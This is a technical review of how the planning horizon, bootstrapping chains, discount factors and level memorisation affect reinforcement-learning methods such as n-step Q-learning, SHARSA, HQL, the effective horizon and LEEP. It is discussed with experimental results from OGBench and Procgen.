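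A check on the data used the same kind of script with two cubes or 16 buttons, and the standard methods improved steadily as these datasets grew. The scripts therefore produce usable data, at least for small versions of the tasks. It's less clear that the horizon explains the difference, because a task with fewer objects is simpler as well as shorter, and these runs also used a lower discount of 0.99.

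### How a small training error can hide a large value error

A combination lock isolates the effect of the horizon better. Park and colleagues built locks with 256 to 4,096 states in a row and two actions in each state. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The reward is $-1$ at every step until the agent reaches the end, and $\gamma=1$. The right action for each state is fixed at random, so the network has to memorise them all.

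They compared two versions of DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network. The one-step version bootstraps after every transition. The 64-step version adds up 64 recorded rewards and bootstraps from the state after that. Each version got a dataset that suited it, with every starting state equally likely. In the 64-step dataset, a segment consisted of 64 right actions or 64 wrong ones. (The wrong segments make the first wrong action look 63 steps worse than it is, which does no harm here.)

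Both versions fitted their own training targets about equally well. However, the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true action values, and its errors increased with distance from the goal. Its success rate also fell faster as the lock grew.

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, give an identity that explains how this can happen. Let $Q_t$ be the estimated value of the right action at step $t$, and let $e_t=Q_t-r_t-Q_{t+1}$ be the amount by which two neighbouring estimates disagree. If the value at the end of the path is known, the error in $Q_t$ is exactly

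$$Q_t-Q_t^*=e_t+e_{t+1}+e_{t+2}+\cdots,$$

with the sum running to the end of the lock. Suppose each disagreement has size 0.1. In a lock of 4,096 states, the error at the start is about 6 if the signs are random and 410 if they are all the same. The mean squared disagreement is 0.01 in both cases, so a programmer who watches only the training loss can't tell them apart. Q-learning takes a maximum over noisy estimates, which tends to push the disagreements in one direction. With 64-step targets the same path needs only 64 bootstraps, and the two errors fall to 0.8 and 6.4.

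Xu and colleagues repeated the lock experiment and found that the one-step error grew about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states. If the disagreements had stayed the same size, their accumulation over a lock eight times as long would have increased the error at most eightfold, so the disagreements must also have grown.

Unfinished training is a plausible cause. DQN bootstraps from a target network, a slowly updated copy of its main network. In Park and colleagues' lock experiments, each update moved this copy 0.5% of the way towards the current network, so it lagged by about 200 updates. At that rate, information from the goal would need some 800,000 updates to travel back through 4,096 bootstraps. Xu and colleagues trained for 1 million updates, which is little more than that minimum if their target network was similarly slow. Park and colleagues trained for 5 million and still found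 large errors. Larger models, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all.

### Lower discounts, fewer bootstraps and shorter chains of decisions

Researchers use "reducing the horizon" to describe at least three different changes. Lowering $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count less. Using $n$-step targets reduces the number of bootstraps between a state and the goal without changing the objective. A hierarchical policy reduces the number of decisions by choosing a subgoal first and then the actions that lead to it.

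Lowering $\gamma$ does limit how far errors can accumulate, because an error $k$ steps ahead now counts only $\gamma^k$ times. But it also shrinks the difference between good and bad actions. Take the state halfway through a lock of 4,096, and suppose again that every disagreement is 0.1 with the same sign:

| Discount | Accumulated error in the right action's value | True gap between right and wrong action |
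|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | about 2,000 |
| 0.999 | 87 | 112 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.0000001 |

The right action is best at every positive discount, so a planner with exact values could use a discount of 0.99. But no realistic training run would make a neural network accurate enough to detect a value gap of one ten-millionth. Unlike in the small random MDPs, all of the loss from a mistake here comes in the distant future.

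Park and colleagues set $n$ to 50 for $n$-step targets in the cube and maze tasks, and to 25 in the puzzles. With $n = 50$, a 4,000-step path through the maze needs 80 bootstraps instead of 4,000. Their hierarchical methods used the same values for the distance to the next subgoal. Hierarchical flow BC only imitates, first the recorded subgoals and then the recorded actions. HIQL combines a hierarchical policy with ordinary one-step value learning.

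Park and colleagues designed SHARSA to shorten both the chain of bootstraps and the chain of decisions. An imitation policy proposes 32 subgoals, and the agent picks the one that a value network scores highest. A second imitation policy then supplies actions that lead there. The value network uses $n$-step targets to learn how well the recorded behaviour does after reaching each subgoal, so value learning never requires maximising over actions. A variant, double SHARSA, also scores 32 candidate actions on the way to the subgoal, using a discount of $1-1/n$, or 0.98 with subgoals 50 steps away. It therefore lowers $\gamma$, but only within a short subtask.

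The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five goals, with a billion transitions for the cubes and puzzles and 100 million for the maze.

| Method | What it shortens | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow BC | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| IQL | nothing | 0 | 19 | 12 | 17 |
| SAC+BC | nothing | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| CRL | avoids bootstrapping | 0 | 19 | 12 | 76 |
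| $n$-step SAC+BC | bootstraps | 0 | 71 | 36 | 91 |
| Hierarchical flow BC | decisions | 27 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| HIQL | decisions | 22 | 10 | 10 | 76 |
| SHARSA | both | 21 | 96 | 71 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | both | 16 | 98 | 72 | 68 |

The comparison between SAC+BC and its $n$-step version is the cleanest because the networks are identical, although Park and colleagues tuned the strength of the imitation penalty separately for each. Using fewer bootstraps raised success on the 20-button puzzle from 16% to 71% but did not help with the cubes. Hierarchy alone made the cubes partly solvable but hardly helped with the puzzles. So the two changes seem to address different problems, and high scores on the puzzles required both.

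No method came close to solving all the tasks. With eight cubes and a billion transitions, SHARSA reached the first goal 99% of the time but almost never reached the other four. With a tenth of the data, its average success rate across the five goals was higher, at 36%. On the 24-button puzzle, no method reached the fifth goal.

Shortening the horizon also didn't help when data was scarce. With 1 million transitions, plain SAC+BC scored 17% on the 20-button puzzle and 3% in the maze, while the $n$-step version scored zero and 1%. With 10 million, the $n$-step version scored much higher than plain SAC+BC on both tasks. It mainly helped by making use of more data rather than by reducing the amount needed.

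### When the recorded actions are bad

An $n$-step target includes the rewards that followed the next $n-1$ recorded actions. If the first action was good and the next one was a blunder, the blunder lowers the target for the first action. A one-step target avoids this because it bootstraps from the action that the current policy would take next.

For a path of $L$ steps, Xu and colleagues approximate the combined effect on the starting state's value as

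$$\text{error}^2\approx\frac{L}{n}\,\ell+\left(1-\frac1n\right)^2L^2\bar A^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the mean squared training error and $\bar A$ is the average amount by which a recorded action falls short of the policy's own choice. The first term assumes that the disagreements have random signs. With $L=1{,}000$ and $\ell=0.01$, one-step targets give an error of about 3.2. If recorded actions lose 0.001 each, 64-step targets reduce this to 1.1. If they lose 0.01 each, 64-step targets increase it to 9.9.

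Xu and colleagues replaced some of the recorded actions in their version of the combination lock with wrong ones. 64-step learning diverged even when only one action in 500 was wrong, which left 88% of the 64-step segments with no wrong actions. The lock is an extreme case because a single wrong action can undo thousands of steps of progress, whereas most robots can recover from a clumsy movement in a few steps.

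Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, found the same problem in the humanoid maze, where $n$-step learning got worse as $n$ grew. In Park and colleagues' experiments, though, 50-step targets worked best in that maze. The two studies used different policies and rewards, and Abraham and colleagues also let the agent collect new data after offline training, so it's hard to say which difference matters most. It may be the amount of data, since Park and colleagues' own $n$-step method failed in the maze with 1 million transitions.

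Abraham and colleagues propose to keep one-step targets and use longer segments only as a check. Acting optimally from now on is, on average, at least as good as following the recorded actions for a while and acting optimally afterwards. Their method, LQL, adds a penalty only when the estimated values violate this inequality. Bad actions in the data do no damage, because they only lower the minimum that the inequality sets for the estimate. Random outcomes are more of a problem, because they can bias the estimate upwards. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, so its value is 5. After a reward of 10, the penalty pushes the estimate up towards 10, but after a reward of 0, it doesn't push the estimate back down. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this bias in tasks with random transitions.

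HQL, the method of Xu and colleagues, decides for each recorded action whether to include it in the target. It samples a few alternative actions from a policy that imitates the data. If the recorded action's estimated value is at least as high as that of the best alternative, the target continues through it. Otherwise, the target bootstraps there. On the corrupted locks, HQL had a lower error than both one-step and 64-step learning at every length.

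Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on six OGBench tasks, training each for 1 million updates offline and another million while the agent collected new data. After both stages, HQL averaged 74% success, LQL 62% and the best ordinary $n$-step method 49%. Half of HQL's 12-point lead over LQL was already present after offline training, when HQL averaged 40% and LQL 34%.

HQL's targets were surprisingly short. Each could have extended to 16 steps, but 77% stopped after one and none went beyond six. On average, this makes the chain of bootstraps only about a quarter shorter, which by the formula above should reduce the accumulated error by little more than a tenth. Fewer bootstraps therefore can't fully explain HQL's results. Xu and colleagues attribute the results to choosing the right targets to extend. In their tests, window length made little difference, but comparing against more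 alternatives, which closes the gate more often, lowered the scores.

Another option is action chunking, which treats several consecutive actions as a single decision. This shortens the chain, and because the value network scores the whole chunk, later mistakes in the chunk don't lower the estimated value of its first action. However, the agent can't react to anything that happens during a chunk, and the number of possible chunks grows quickly with their length. With chunks of eight actions, action chunking solved two of the manipulation tasks completely but scored zero in both humanoid mazes. Combining it with HQL raised the average over all six tasks from 45% to 81%. On eight longer manipulation tasks, with episodes of 1,000 to 5,000 steps and $\gamma=0.9999$, the combination averaged 82%, compared with 53% for 100-step targets and 46% for 200-step targets. Those runs used a single random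 seed each.

### Distant goals can spoil the policy

Better value estimates don't guarantee a good policy. In goal-reaching tasks, programmers usually create training examples by taking a later state from the same trajectory and treating it as the agent's goal. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, varied how far ahead these goals were. At test time, they removed the long-range part of the problem by using a perfect planner to give the policy one nearby subgoal after another.

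Imitation policies trained on distant goals did much worse at reaching nearby goals. The test was the same for all policies, so the greater difficulty of distant goals can't explain this. The drop was smaller for policies that also learned from values, and how much smaller depended on the training objective.

A distant goal reveals little about the next action. Suppose a robot has to move three objects, in any order. A state recorded a second later shows which object the robot was reaching for. The final state doesn't, because it looks the same for all six orders. Zhou and colleagues prove that the information a future state contains about the current action, given the current state, never increases with distance. A policy trained mostly on uninformative goals learns to ignore the goal, even when it is nearby.

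Value estimates add information, but this information also weakens with distance from the goal. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, one wasted step lowers the value by about 0.009 when the goal is 10 steps away and by 0.00007 when it is 500 steps away.

Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly small changes in the goal altered the chosen action. As the training goals became more distant, the action became less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the current state. To test whether this caused the poor performance, they trained a teacher on nearby goals only, then trained the long-range policy to match how the teacher's actions changed with the state. This improved results across 16 tasks, most of all in manipulation with several objects. However, distance alone did not explain the poor performance, because policies often handled distant goals well if the training data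 also contained plenty of nearby ones. This may help explain why a hierarchical policy could partly solve the cube task, because its lower level trains only on nearby subgoals.

### Do short segments lose information?

Nidadala and Guthi (2026) argue in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that cutting trajectories into short segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data, and they give three examples.

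In the first example, the agent chooses left or right and walks down a long corridor. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 if it chose left and 0 if it chose right. The learner sees only segments that start after the choice and can't see which corridor it is in, so nothing in its data connects the choice to the reward. In the second example, a greedy action gives a reward of 1 per step but triggers a large penalty at the end. A learner that adds up only the rewards within a short segment will always prefer the greedy action. In the third example, the two choices lead to different corridors, but the learner's representation maps both corridors to the same features, and its segments again leave out both the choice and the ending.

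Each example is correct under its assumptions, but in all of them the learner discards the link between one segment and the next. Q-learning learns from single transitions, the shortest possible segments, and with enough data it still finds the optimal policy in a finite MDP. It can do this because every transition includes the action and the target includes the value of the next state, which summarises everything after it.

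The $n$-step methods of Park and colleagues also have both features. In the corridor example, a segment that begins with the choice ends in a state on the left or the right, and the choice is credited with the final reward through the value of that state. The greedy action would be penalized in the same way. So the first two examples don't apply to these methods, although Nidadala and Guthi list $n$-step targets and hierarchical policies among the techniques they have in mind.

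The third example comes closer. SHARSA describes a subgoal only by the features that define a goal, which in the maze are the humanoid's coordinates. Reaching a spot upright and reaching it face down therefore count as the same subgoal, and the value network can only learn an average over the two. Park and colleagues mention a related weakness, which is that their methods assume the recorded actions are close to optimal within each segment. Either problem could limit how good the learned policy gets, but neither makes the best policy unidentifiable in the four robot tasks.

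### Short rollouts with a learned model

The methods in these experiments are model-free, and Park and colleagues left model-based methods for future work. A learned model offers another way to keep bad recorded actions from counting against the current policy, because the learner can simulate what that policy would do instead. However, the model's predictions will contain errors.

Suppose each prediction adds an error of $\delta$, and the task multiplies any existing error by $c$ per step. After $k$ steps, the predicted state is off by up to

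$$\delta\,(1+c+c^2+\cdots+c^{k-1}).$$

If $c=1$, the error after 50 steps is $50\delta$. If $c=1.1$, as when a robot is losing its balance, the error is $32\delta$ after 15 steps and about $1{,}160\delta$ after 50. If $c=0.9$, it never exceeds $10\delta$. A fixed rollout length is therefore too long in some states and needlessly short in others. A tolerance of $10\delta$ would allow about 7 steps at $c=1.1$, 10 at $c=1$ and any number at $c=0.9$.

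$\delta$ and $c$ are unknown, but the learner can train several models on the same data and stop a rollout when their predictions diverge. This catches errors caused by a lack of data, but it can miss errors that all the models share, for example if none of them can represent a collision properly.

A model-based system can combine short rollouts with a long discount horizon. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner et al., 2025), rolls its model forward about 15 steps at a time and uses a discount of 0.997, which gives a discount horizon of 333 steps. A value network estimates the return after the rollout ends, which carries about 96% of the total discount weight. The predicted rewards thus work like an $n$-step target, but they introduce model error instead of the bias that comes from using recorded actions. Only the value network has to predict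 hundreds of steps ahead, and its errors can accumulate from one bootstrap to the next.

### Changing the discount itself

Average-reward methods remove the discount. An average-reward actor-critic, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates values, subtracts an estimate $\hat\rho$ of the average reward from every reward and uses the target $r-\hat\rho+V(s')$. This is useful with neural networks because it removes a large constant from the values. At $\gamma=0.999$ and an average reward of 1, every discounted value contains a constant of about 1,000, while the differences that matter for decisions may be only a few units, so a network accurate to within 1% could still get those differences wrong. Subtracting the average doesn't shorten the chain of bootstraps, though, and without a discount nothing in the target damps the errors that travel along it.

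A discount can also vary from state to state, so that the learner looks far ahead only where its value estimates are reliable. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to choose a discount between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. If this network is trained to minimise the ordinary temporal-difference error, it can reduce the error without learning anything about the task, because lowering the discount makes the target depend less on a noisy value estimate.

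In a navigation task, the learned discount became almost the same in every state, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. Testing the discount on held-out data didn't help, because the discount fell to 0.9, the lowest value allowed, in all three reported environments.

To keep the network from making $\gamma(s)$ small everywhere, Wang and colleagues compare the one-step target $r+\gamma(s)V(s')$ with an $n$-step return that uses a separate reference discount and that the network can't change. The standard deviation rose to 0.022.

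The network is arguably learning where to correct errors in the value estimates. If those estimates were exactly right for the reference discount, setting $\gamma(s)$ to the reference discount in every state would make the one-step target match the average $n$-step return. Any remaining variation in $\gamma(s)$ would therefore have to come from errors in the estimates. Learning where to correct them could still be useful, but the resulting discount doesn't measure how far ahead the agent should plan.

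On a simulated humanoid, SAC, a standard actor-critic method, earned a reward of about 5,370 with a fixed discount and 6,910 with the learned one. A simpler rule based on uncertainty reached 6,610, so most of the gain didn't require the new training objective. The held-out method scored only 616, which suggests that a discount near 0.9 is much too low for this task. On the navigation task, it scored 27.3, almost the same as the fixed discount's 27.8. The learned discount scored 28.3, a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

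Wang and colleagues also ran a four-week test in a recommender system on the logistics platform of JD.com, the Chinese retailer where several of them work. The adaptive version beat ordinary SAC by a statistically significant margin.

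## Comparisons across benchmark tasks and unseen levels

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) compares 155 tasks to look for a property that separates those neural-network methods master quickly from those they never learn. It covers many tasks because experiments on a few robot tasks can't explain this difference, although they can show the effect of changing the discount or the number of bootstraps.

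Their dataset, BRIDGE, contains 67 Atari games, 33 small grid worlds and 55 levels from Procgen, a collection of video games with program-generated levels. Each task is deterministic and always starts in the same state. The tasks have 3 to 18 actions and last 10 to 200 steps. For every task, a program visited all the reachable states and recorded each transition and reward. This let Laidlaw and colleagues compute the best possible score exactly and check whether PPO and DQN reached it within 5 million steps. PPO did so in 95 tasks and DQN in 117.

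### When random play reveals the best action

In 104 of the 155 tasks, always taking the action with the highest value under a uniformly random policy is optimal. PPO solved 77% of those tasks but only 29% of the others.

In such a task, a learner can find the best action by trying each one, playing randomly until the end of the episode, and comparing the average totals. Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called GORP, for "greedy over random policy":

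1. From the current state, try every sequence of $k$ actions.
2. After each sequence, play randomly to the end of the episode. Do this $m$ times and average the total reward.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence, and repeat from the next state.

An episode has $H$ steps at which the algorithm must choose. Each choice takes $A^km$ episodes of $H$ transitions, so the total is

$$H^2A^km=H^2A^{\,k+\log_Am}$$

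transitions. The effective horizon is the smallest possible value of the exponent,

$$E=\min_k\left(k+\log_Am_k\right),$$

where $m_k$ is the smallest number of rollouts that gives GORP at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. (Laidlaw and colleagues write $H$ for this quantity and $T$ for the episode length.) Multiplying the number of rollouts by $A$ costs as much data as looking one step further ahead, which is why the formula can add the two parts together.

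Suppose there are four actions. One gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and two others end it with no reward. The fourth opens a door to a room where one action gives a reward of 2 and the other three give nothing. After opening the door, random play yields an average reward of only 0.5. With $k=1$, GORP therefore usually takes the reward of 1, and however many rollouts it uses, its chance of choosing the door stays below one half. With $k=2$, it tries every pair of actions and finds the reward of 2 with a single rollout of each pair. The effective horizon is $2+\log_41=2$.

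Longer tasks show how much the effective horizon can differ from the distance to the reward. Suppose a task has ten steps with two actions at each, and only one sequence of ten actions earns a reward of 1. After a correct first action, random play completes the sequence once in 512 tries on average. If GORP with $k=1$ breaks ties at random, it needs about 240 rollouts per action for an even chance of choosing every action correctly. The effective horizon is then $1+\log_2240\approx8.9$, and other values of $k$ barely lower it.

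Now suppose that every correct action earns a reward of 1 until the agent makes its first mistake. A rollout totals at least 1 if its first action is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so a single rollout is enough and the effective horizon is 1. The effective horizon is still 1 if the agent receives the total reward only at the end of the episode, because each rollout's total stays the same.

The single-sequence task and the delayed-reward task both give all their reward on the tenth step. A measure of how far ahead the reward lies would be the same for both, yet one needs about 240 times as many rollouts as the other. The difference depends on how often random play reveals which action was better.

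### How well the measure predicts PPO's results

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the effective horizon is at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway. With three actions, the formula gives a bound of about 180 million transitions. PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million, so the bound is more than 100 times too high, but it is still far below the worst-case bound for a task of this size, which is about $10^{25}$.

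The next table compares the effective horizon with four older measures on all the tasks. The correlation shows how well each measure's ranking of the tasks PPO solved matches the amount of data PPO needed. The error factor is the median ratio between the predicted and actual amounts. The last column gives the share of tasks for which each measure, at its best threshold, correctly predicts whether PPO will succeed.

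| Measure | Rank correlation | Typical error factor | Success predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for $A$ and $H$ | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Random episodes needed to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Steps of reward needed to choose well, ignoring later rewards | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| $SAH$, for systematic exploration | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
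| DQN's actual data needs | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

The worst-case bound is little or no better at predicting whether PPO will succeed than always guessing that it will, which would be right 61% of the time. The effective horizon ranks the tasks about as well as DQN's own results do, but its absolute predictions are much less accurate. For DQN, its correlation is 0.74 and its predictions are typically off by a factor of 67.

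The $SAH$ bound has a smaller error factor but ranks the tasks badly. It describes a learner that seeks out untried actions, whereas PPO and DQN explore mostly at random.

### Tasks with random transitions

GORP relies on repeatedly returning to exactly the same state, which may be impossible when transitions are random. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness to the 155 tasks by making the game repeat the agent's previous action on 25% of steps. In more than half of the modified tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return.

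Their stochastic effective horizon replaces the number of rollouts with the accuracy that the learner needs:

$$\bar E=\min_k\left(k+\log_A\frac{1}{\Delta_k^2}\right).$$

The calculation of $\Delta_k$ starts from the random policy's action values and applies $k-1$ rounds of value iteration. $\Delta_k$ is the smallest gap between the resulting values of the best and next-best actions in any state, with total reward scaled to at most 1. The formula applies only if acting greedily on these values is optimal. With four actions and $k=1$, a gap of 0.1 gives an effective horizon of 4.3, and 0.01 gives 7.6.

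A new algorithm, SQIRL, also explores randomly, but it uses a neural network to estimate action values across many states instead of averaging at a single one. It then bootstraps $k-1$ times. Laidlaw and colleagues tried values of $k$ up to 5, so the chain never contained more than four bootstraps. The number of transitions that suffices is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{k\,H^3A^{\bar E}}{\varepsilon},$$

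multiplied by a term for the complexity of the function approximator. For general function classes, the bound also contains a factor of $5^k$, because errors can grow with every bootstrap.

SQIRL solved 69 of the modified tasks, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that neither solved. On tasks that both methods in a pair solved, the rank correlation between the amounts of data they required was 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO, 0.56 for SQIRL and DQN, and 0.48 for PPO and DQN. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned $k$ and the number of rollouts separately for each task, so they present SQIRL as a way to understand PPO and DQN, not replace them.

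### What the correlations can establish

These results are good evidence that the older measures don't explain how PPO performs. Episode length and the number of actions can't explain the correlation on their own, because the worst-case bound contains both and still ranks the tasks badly.

It is harder to conclude that PPO succeeds because the effective horizon is short, since tasks with informative rewards may be easy for several reasons at once. People also tend to choose benchmark games that earlier methods could at least partly learn, so the share of tasks in which random play reveals the best action may be much lower outside these benchmarks. Random play would probably be close to useless in the robot task with eight cubes, where random movements almost never put every cube in place.

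A better test is to change one task and see whether the effective horizon predicts the effect. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the grid worlds with extra rewards for progress, which leave the optimal policy unchanged. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in data needs was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The measure that ignores later rewards had correlations of 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN, so it predicted DQN's results better. The evidence for the effective horizon is therefore weaker within tasks than across them.

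The analysis also sets $\gamma=1$ throughout, so it doesn't test whether a different discount would make learning faster. A designer can't use the effective horizon to decide in advance whether a new task is worth attempting, because computing the horizon exactly requires a complete table of the task.

### From one level to many

An agent can solve a BRIDGE task by memorising a single sequence of actions, since the level never changes. The same sequence would probably fail on a different level. Researchers test whether an agent has learned something more general by training it on a limited set of levels and then scoring it on new ones from the same generator.

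Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compared scores on training levels and new levels in CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin at the end. After 256 million frames of training on 500 levels, their baseline agent averaged 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels averaged 9.14 on the same 500 and 9.05 on new ones. Training on more levels removed nearly all of the gap but slightly lowered the score on the original 500.

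The gap can still be severe in recent tests. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO on 200 levels of eight Procgen games, tested it on 100 others and compared its scores with random play on the same levels. In heist, where the agent must collect keys and open locks to reach a gem worth 10, PPO averaged 6.94 on the training levels after 25 million steps. On new levels it averaged 3.00, compared with 3.15 for random play, so training had no measurable benefit there.

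Not every game was like this. In fruitbot, PPO averaged 22.89 on new levels after 8 million steps, compared with −2.66 for random play, and its score on the training levels was only 1.22 higher. A small gap isn't always good news, though. In CoinRun the gap was just 0.02 after 8 million steps, but the agent earned only 5.72 on new levels. It had simply not learned the game very well yet. (Keshari's shorter runs were weaker than standard Procgen agents, so they say more about how to read a gap than about what PPO can achieve.)

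### Why the best training policy can be the wrong one

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that poor performance on unseen levels is partly due to the objective itself, and not only to ordinary overfitting that a better image classifier would cure. In their example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are.

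In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so using the map is the better strategy. In new zoos, it may misread some maps, and if it reads fewer than 95% correctly, it would do better to look through the windows. Yet in any particular zoo, the best policy is to go straight to the otters, so a policy can be best for an unknown zoo even though it's suboptimal in every possible one.

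The map contains all the information the robot needs, so an observer who could read it perfectly would describe the task as an ordinary MDP. But the robot hasn't learned to interpret the new map, so the otters' location is effectively hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues model this as a partially observable MDP, which they call the epistemic POMDP. At the start of each episode, one MDP is drawn at random from those consistent with the training data, weighted by how probable each one is. The agent sees the state but not which MDP it is in. If the probabilities are right, the policy with the highest expected return in this POMDP is also the best policy for new levels.

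The best policy may then need memory, because failed attempts reveal something about the hidden MDP. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which the agent guesses what kind of clothing an image shows. It loses 1 point for every wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. DQN learned to give one label for each image, and when that label was wrong on a new image, it repeated the same guess at every step.

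Suppose the agent should assign a probability of 80% to "shirt" and 20% to "coat". Always guessing "shirt" loses 1 per step forever in 20% of cases, for an average discounted loss of $0.2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 20 at $\gamma=0.99$. Guessing "shirt" first and then "coat" loses only 0.2 on average. If the agent has no memory, its best policy is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2. It then guesses "shirt" two-thirds of the time and loses about 0.8 on average. All of these policies can be perfect on the training images, where the agent knows the labels, so the training reward does not favor policies that recover from mistakes.

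#### Tests of the argument

Keshari's results partly fit this explanation. PPO learns a probability for each action, and the agent can either sample from these probabilities or follow a deterministic policy that always takes the most probable action. In heist, after 8 million steps, the sampled policy completed about 29% of the new levels and the deterministic policy about 5%, while random play completed about 32%. In miner, the sampled policy scored 5.93 and the deterministic policy 0.60, below the random score of 1.17. A deterministic agent that gets stuck may repeat the same failing moves indefinitely.

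However, Keshari didn't isolate this mechanism, and in heist the deterministic policy also scored below random play on the training levels. In fruitbot, the deterministic policy beat sampling on new levels in all six runs, so adding randomness everywhere isn't a reliable fix. Similarly, Ghosh and colleagues prove that a general bonus for random behaviour can fail badly, because the right amount of randomness depends on what the agent is unsure about.

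Their own method, LEEP, trains four PPO policies on different but overlapping random selections of the training levels. A penalty keeps each policy close to a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four assigns high probability. They tested LEEP with 200 training levels and five random seeds on four Procgen games that have large gaps between scores on training levels and new ones. On new levels, it scored clearly higher than PPO in maze, heist and dodgeball, and about the same in bigfish. When they reduced the maze game to 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of its untrained starting policy, a decline that LEEP avoided. An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO but did not match LEEP, so averaging several networks explains only part of the improvement.

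Imitation learning provides further support. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) asked people to demonstrate Procgen's maze and heist games. Some saw the whole level, while others saw only the area around the agent and had to explore. The learner always received the full images. On the 200 training levels, policies trained on either kind of demonstration scored similarly. On new levels, the policy that imitated the explorers kept improving with training, while the policy that imitated people who saw the whole level got slightly worse.

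People who had to explore the mazes took 52 steps on average, compared with 29 for people with a full view, so the explorers also supplied more data. Zisselman and colleagues checked whether this mattered by collecting extra demonstrations from the people with a full view until the number of steps matched, and the policy trained on them still overfitted. They found an even larger effect with a real robot that inserted pegs into holes. After training on a square and a star, the policy that imitated fully informed experts succeeded in 20% of attempts with a plus-shaped peg and 17% with an ellipse. When the experts couldn't see the shape of the hole, the rates were 100% and 96%.

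### Memorised levels

Bertran and colleagues explain the gap in terms of the training data. They call each training level an instance, a fixed function under which a given sequence of actions always produces the same observations and rewards. Each level is therefore predictable, even though the game as a whole may be unpredictable. An agent that recognises the level, perhaps from its background or the positions of the first two enemies, can earn more by following a memorised route.

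Memorising training levels resembles speed-running, in which a player finishes a familiar game as fast as possible. A player who knows that no enemy is waiting behind a wall can jump over it at full speed, but a newcomer should look first. Bertran and colleagues prove that a policy based only on the information that carries over to new levels can be suboptimal on the training levels, so maximising training reward can favour memorisation.

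The CoinRun agents behaved roughly as this account predicts. On the 500 training levels, the agent that had trained on unlimited levels took 4.65 more steps than the baseline to reach the coin, in episodes of about 45 to 50 steps. The difference varied widely between levels. On new levels, the difference was only 1.5 steps.

Memory helps an agent recover from mistakes, but it can also help the agent recognise a level. Bertran and colleagues tried to limit this recognition by dividing the levels into groups and training a separate policy on each, with most of the network shared. They collected all the training data with the average of these policies, which made the agent less likely to learn a risky shortcut that worked in only one group. The method scored 8.23 on new levels, about halfway between the baseline's 7.47 and the 9.05 of the agent trained on unlimited levels.

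Planning with a learned model might also help an agent adapt, because it can work out a new route instead of recalling an old one. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that agents that plan using only the relevant parts of the state perform better outside the training tasks. But the learned models generated some unreachable target states, and most of the planners pursued them anyway. Adding a component that rejects such targets improved several kinds of planner.

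### Whether the horizon affects the gap

None of these experiments on unseen levels varied the discount or the episode length while keeping everything else the same. Heist takes longer than a simple maze, but it also has locks, keys and a required order, so its large gap can't be attributed to its length.

Several upper bounds do grow with the horizon. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the average return on all levels falls short of the training return by at most

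$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}(1-M),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value and $M$ is the probability that a randomly drawn level belongs to the training set. For a game with a practically unlimited number of levels, $M$ is close to zero. The bound then reduces to the largest difference that any two returns could have, which would be true without any training.

The bound from Bertran and colleagues is more informative. It is proportional to the largest possible value and to $\sqrt{I/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training levels and $I$ measures how much information the policy contains about which levels it was trained on. Quadrupling the number of levels halves the bound if $I$ stays the same. A longer discount horizon raises the largest possible value, but it doesn't change the bound as a share of that value unless it also changes $I$.

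For imitation, Zisselman and colleagues prove a bound proportional to the episode length, because a wrong action at any step might lose all the reward. In the theory behind LEEP, the penalty for disagreement between policies grows faster, as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.99$, with four policies and rewards of up to 1, the theory requires a penalty weight of at least 3,500. Ghosh and colleagues used a weight of 1 (on a slightly different penalty), so their experiments don't test this dependence.

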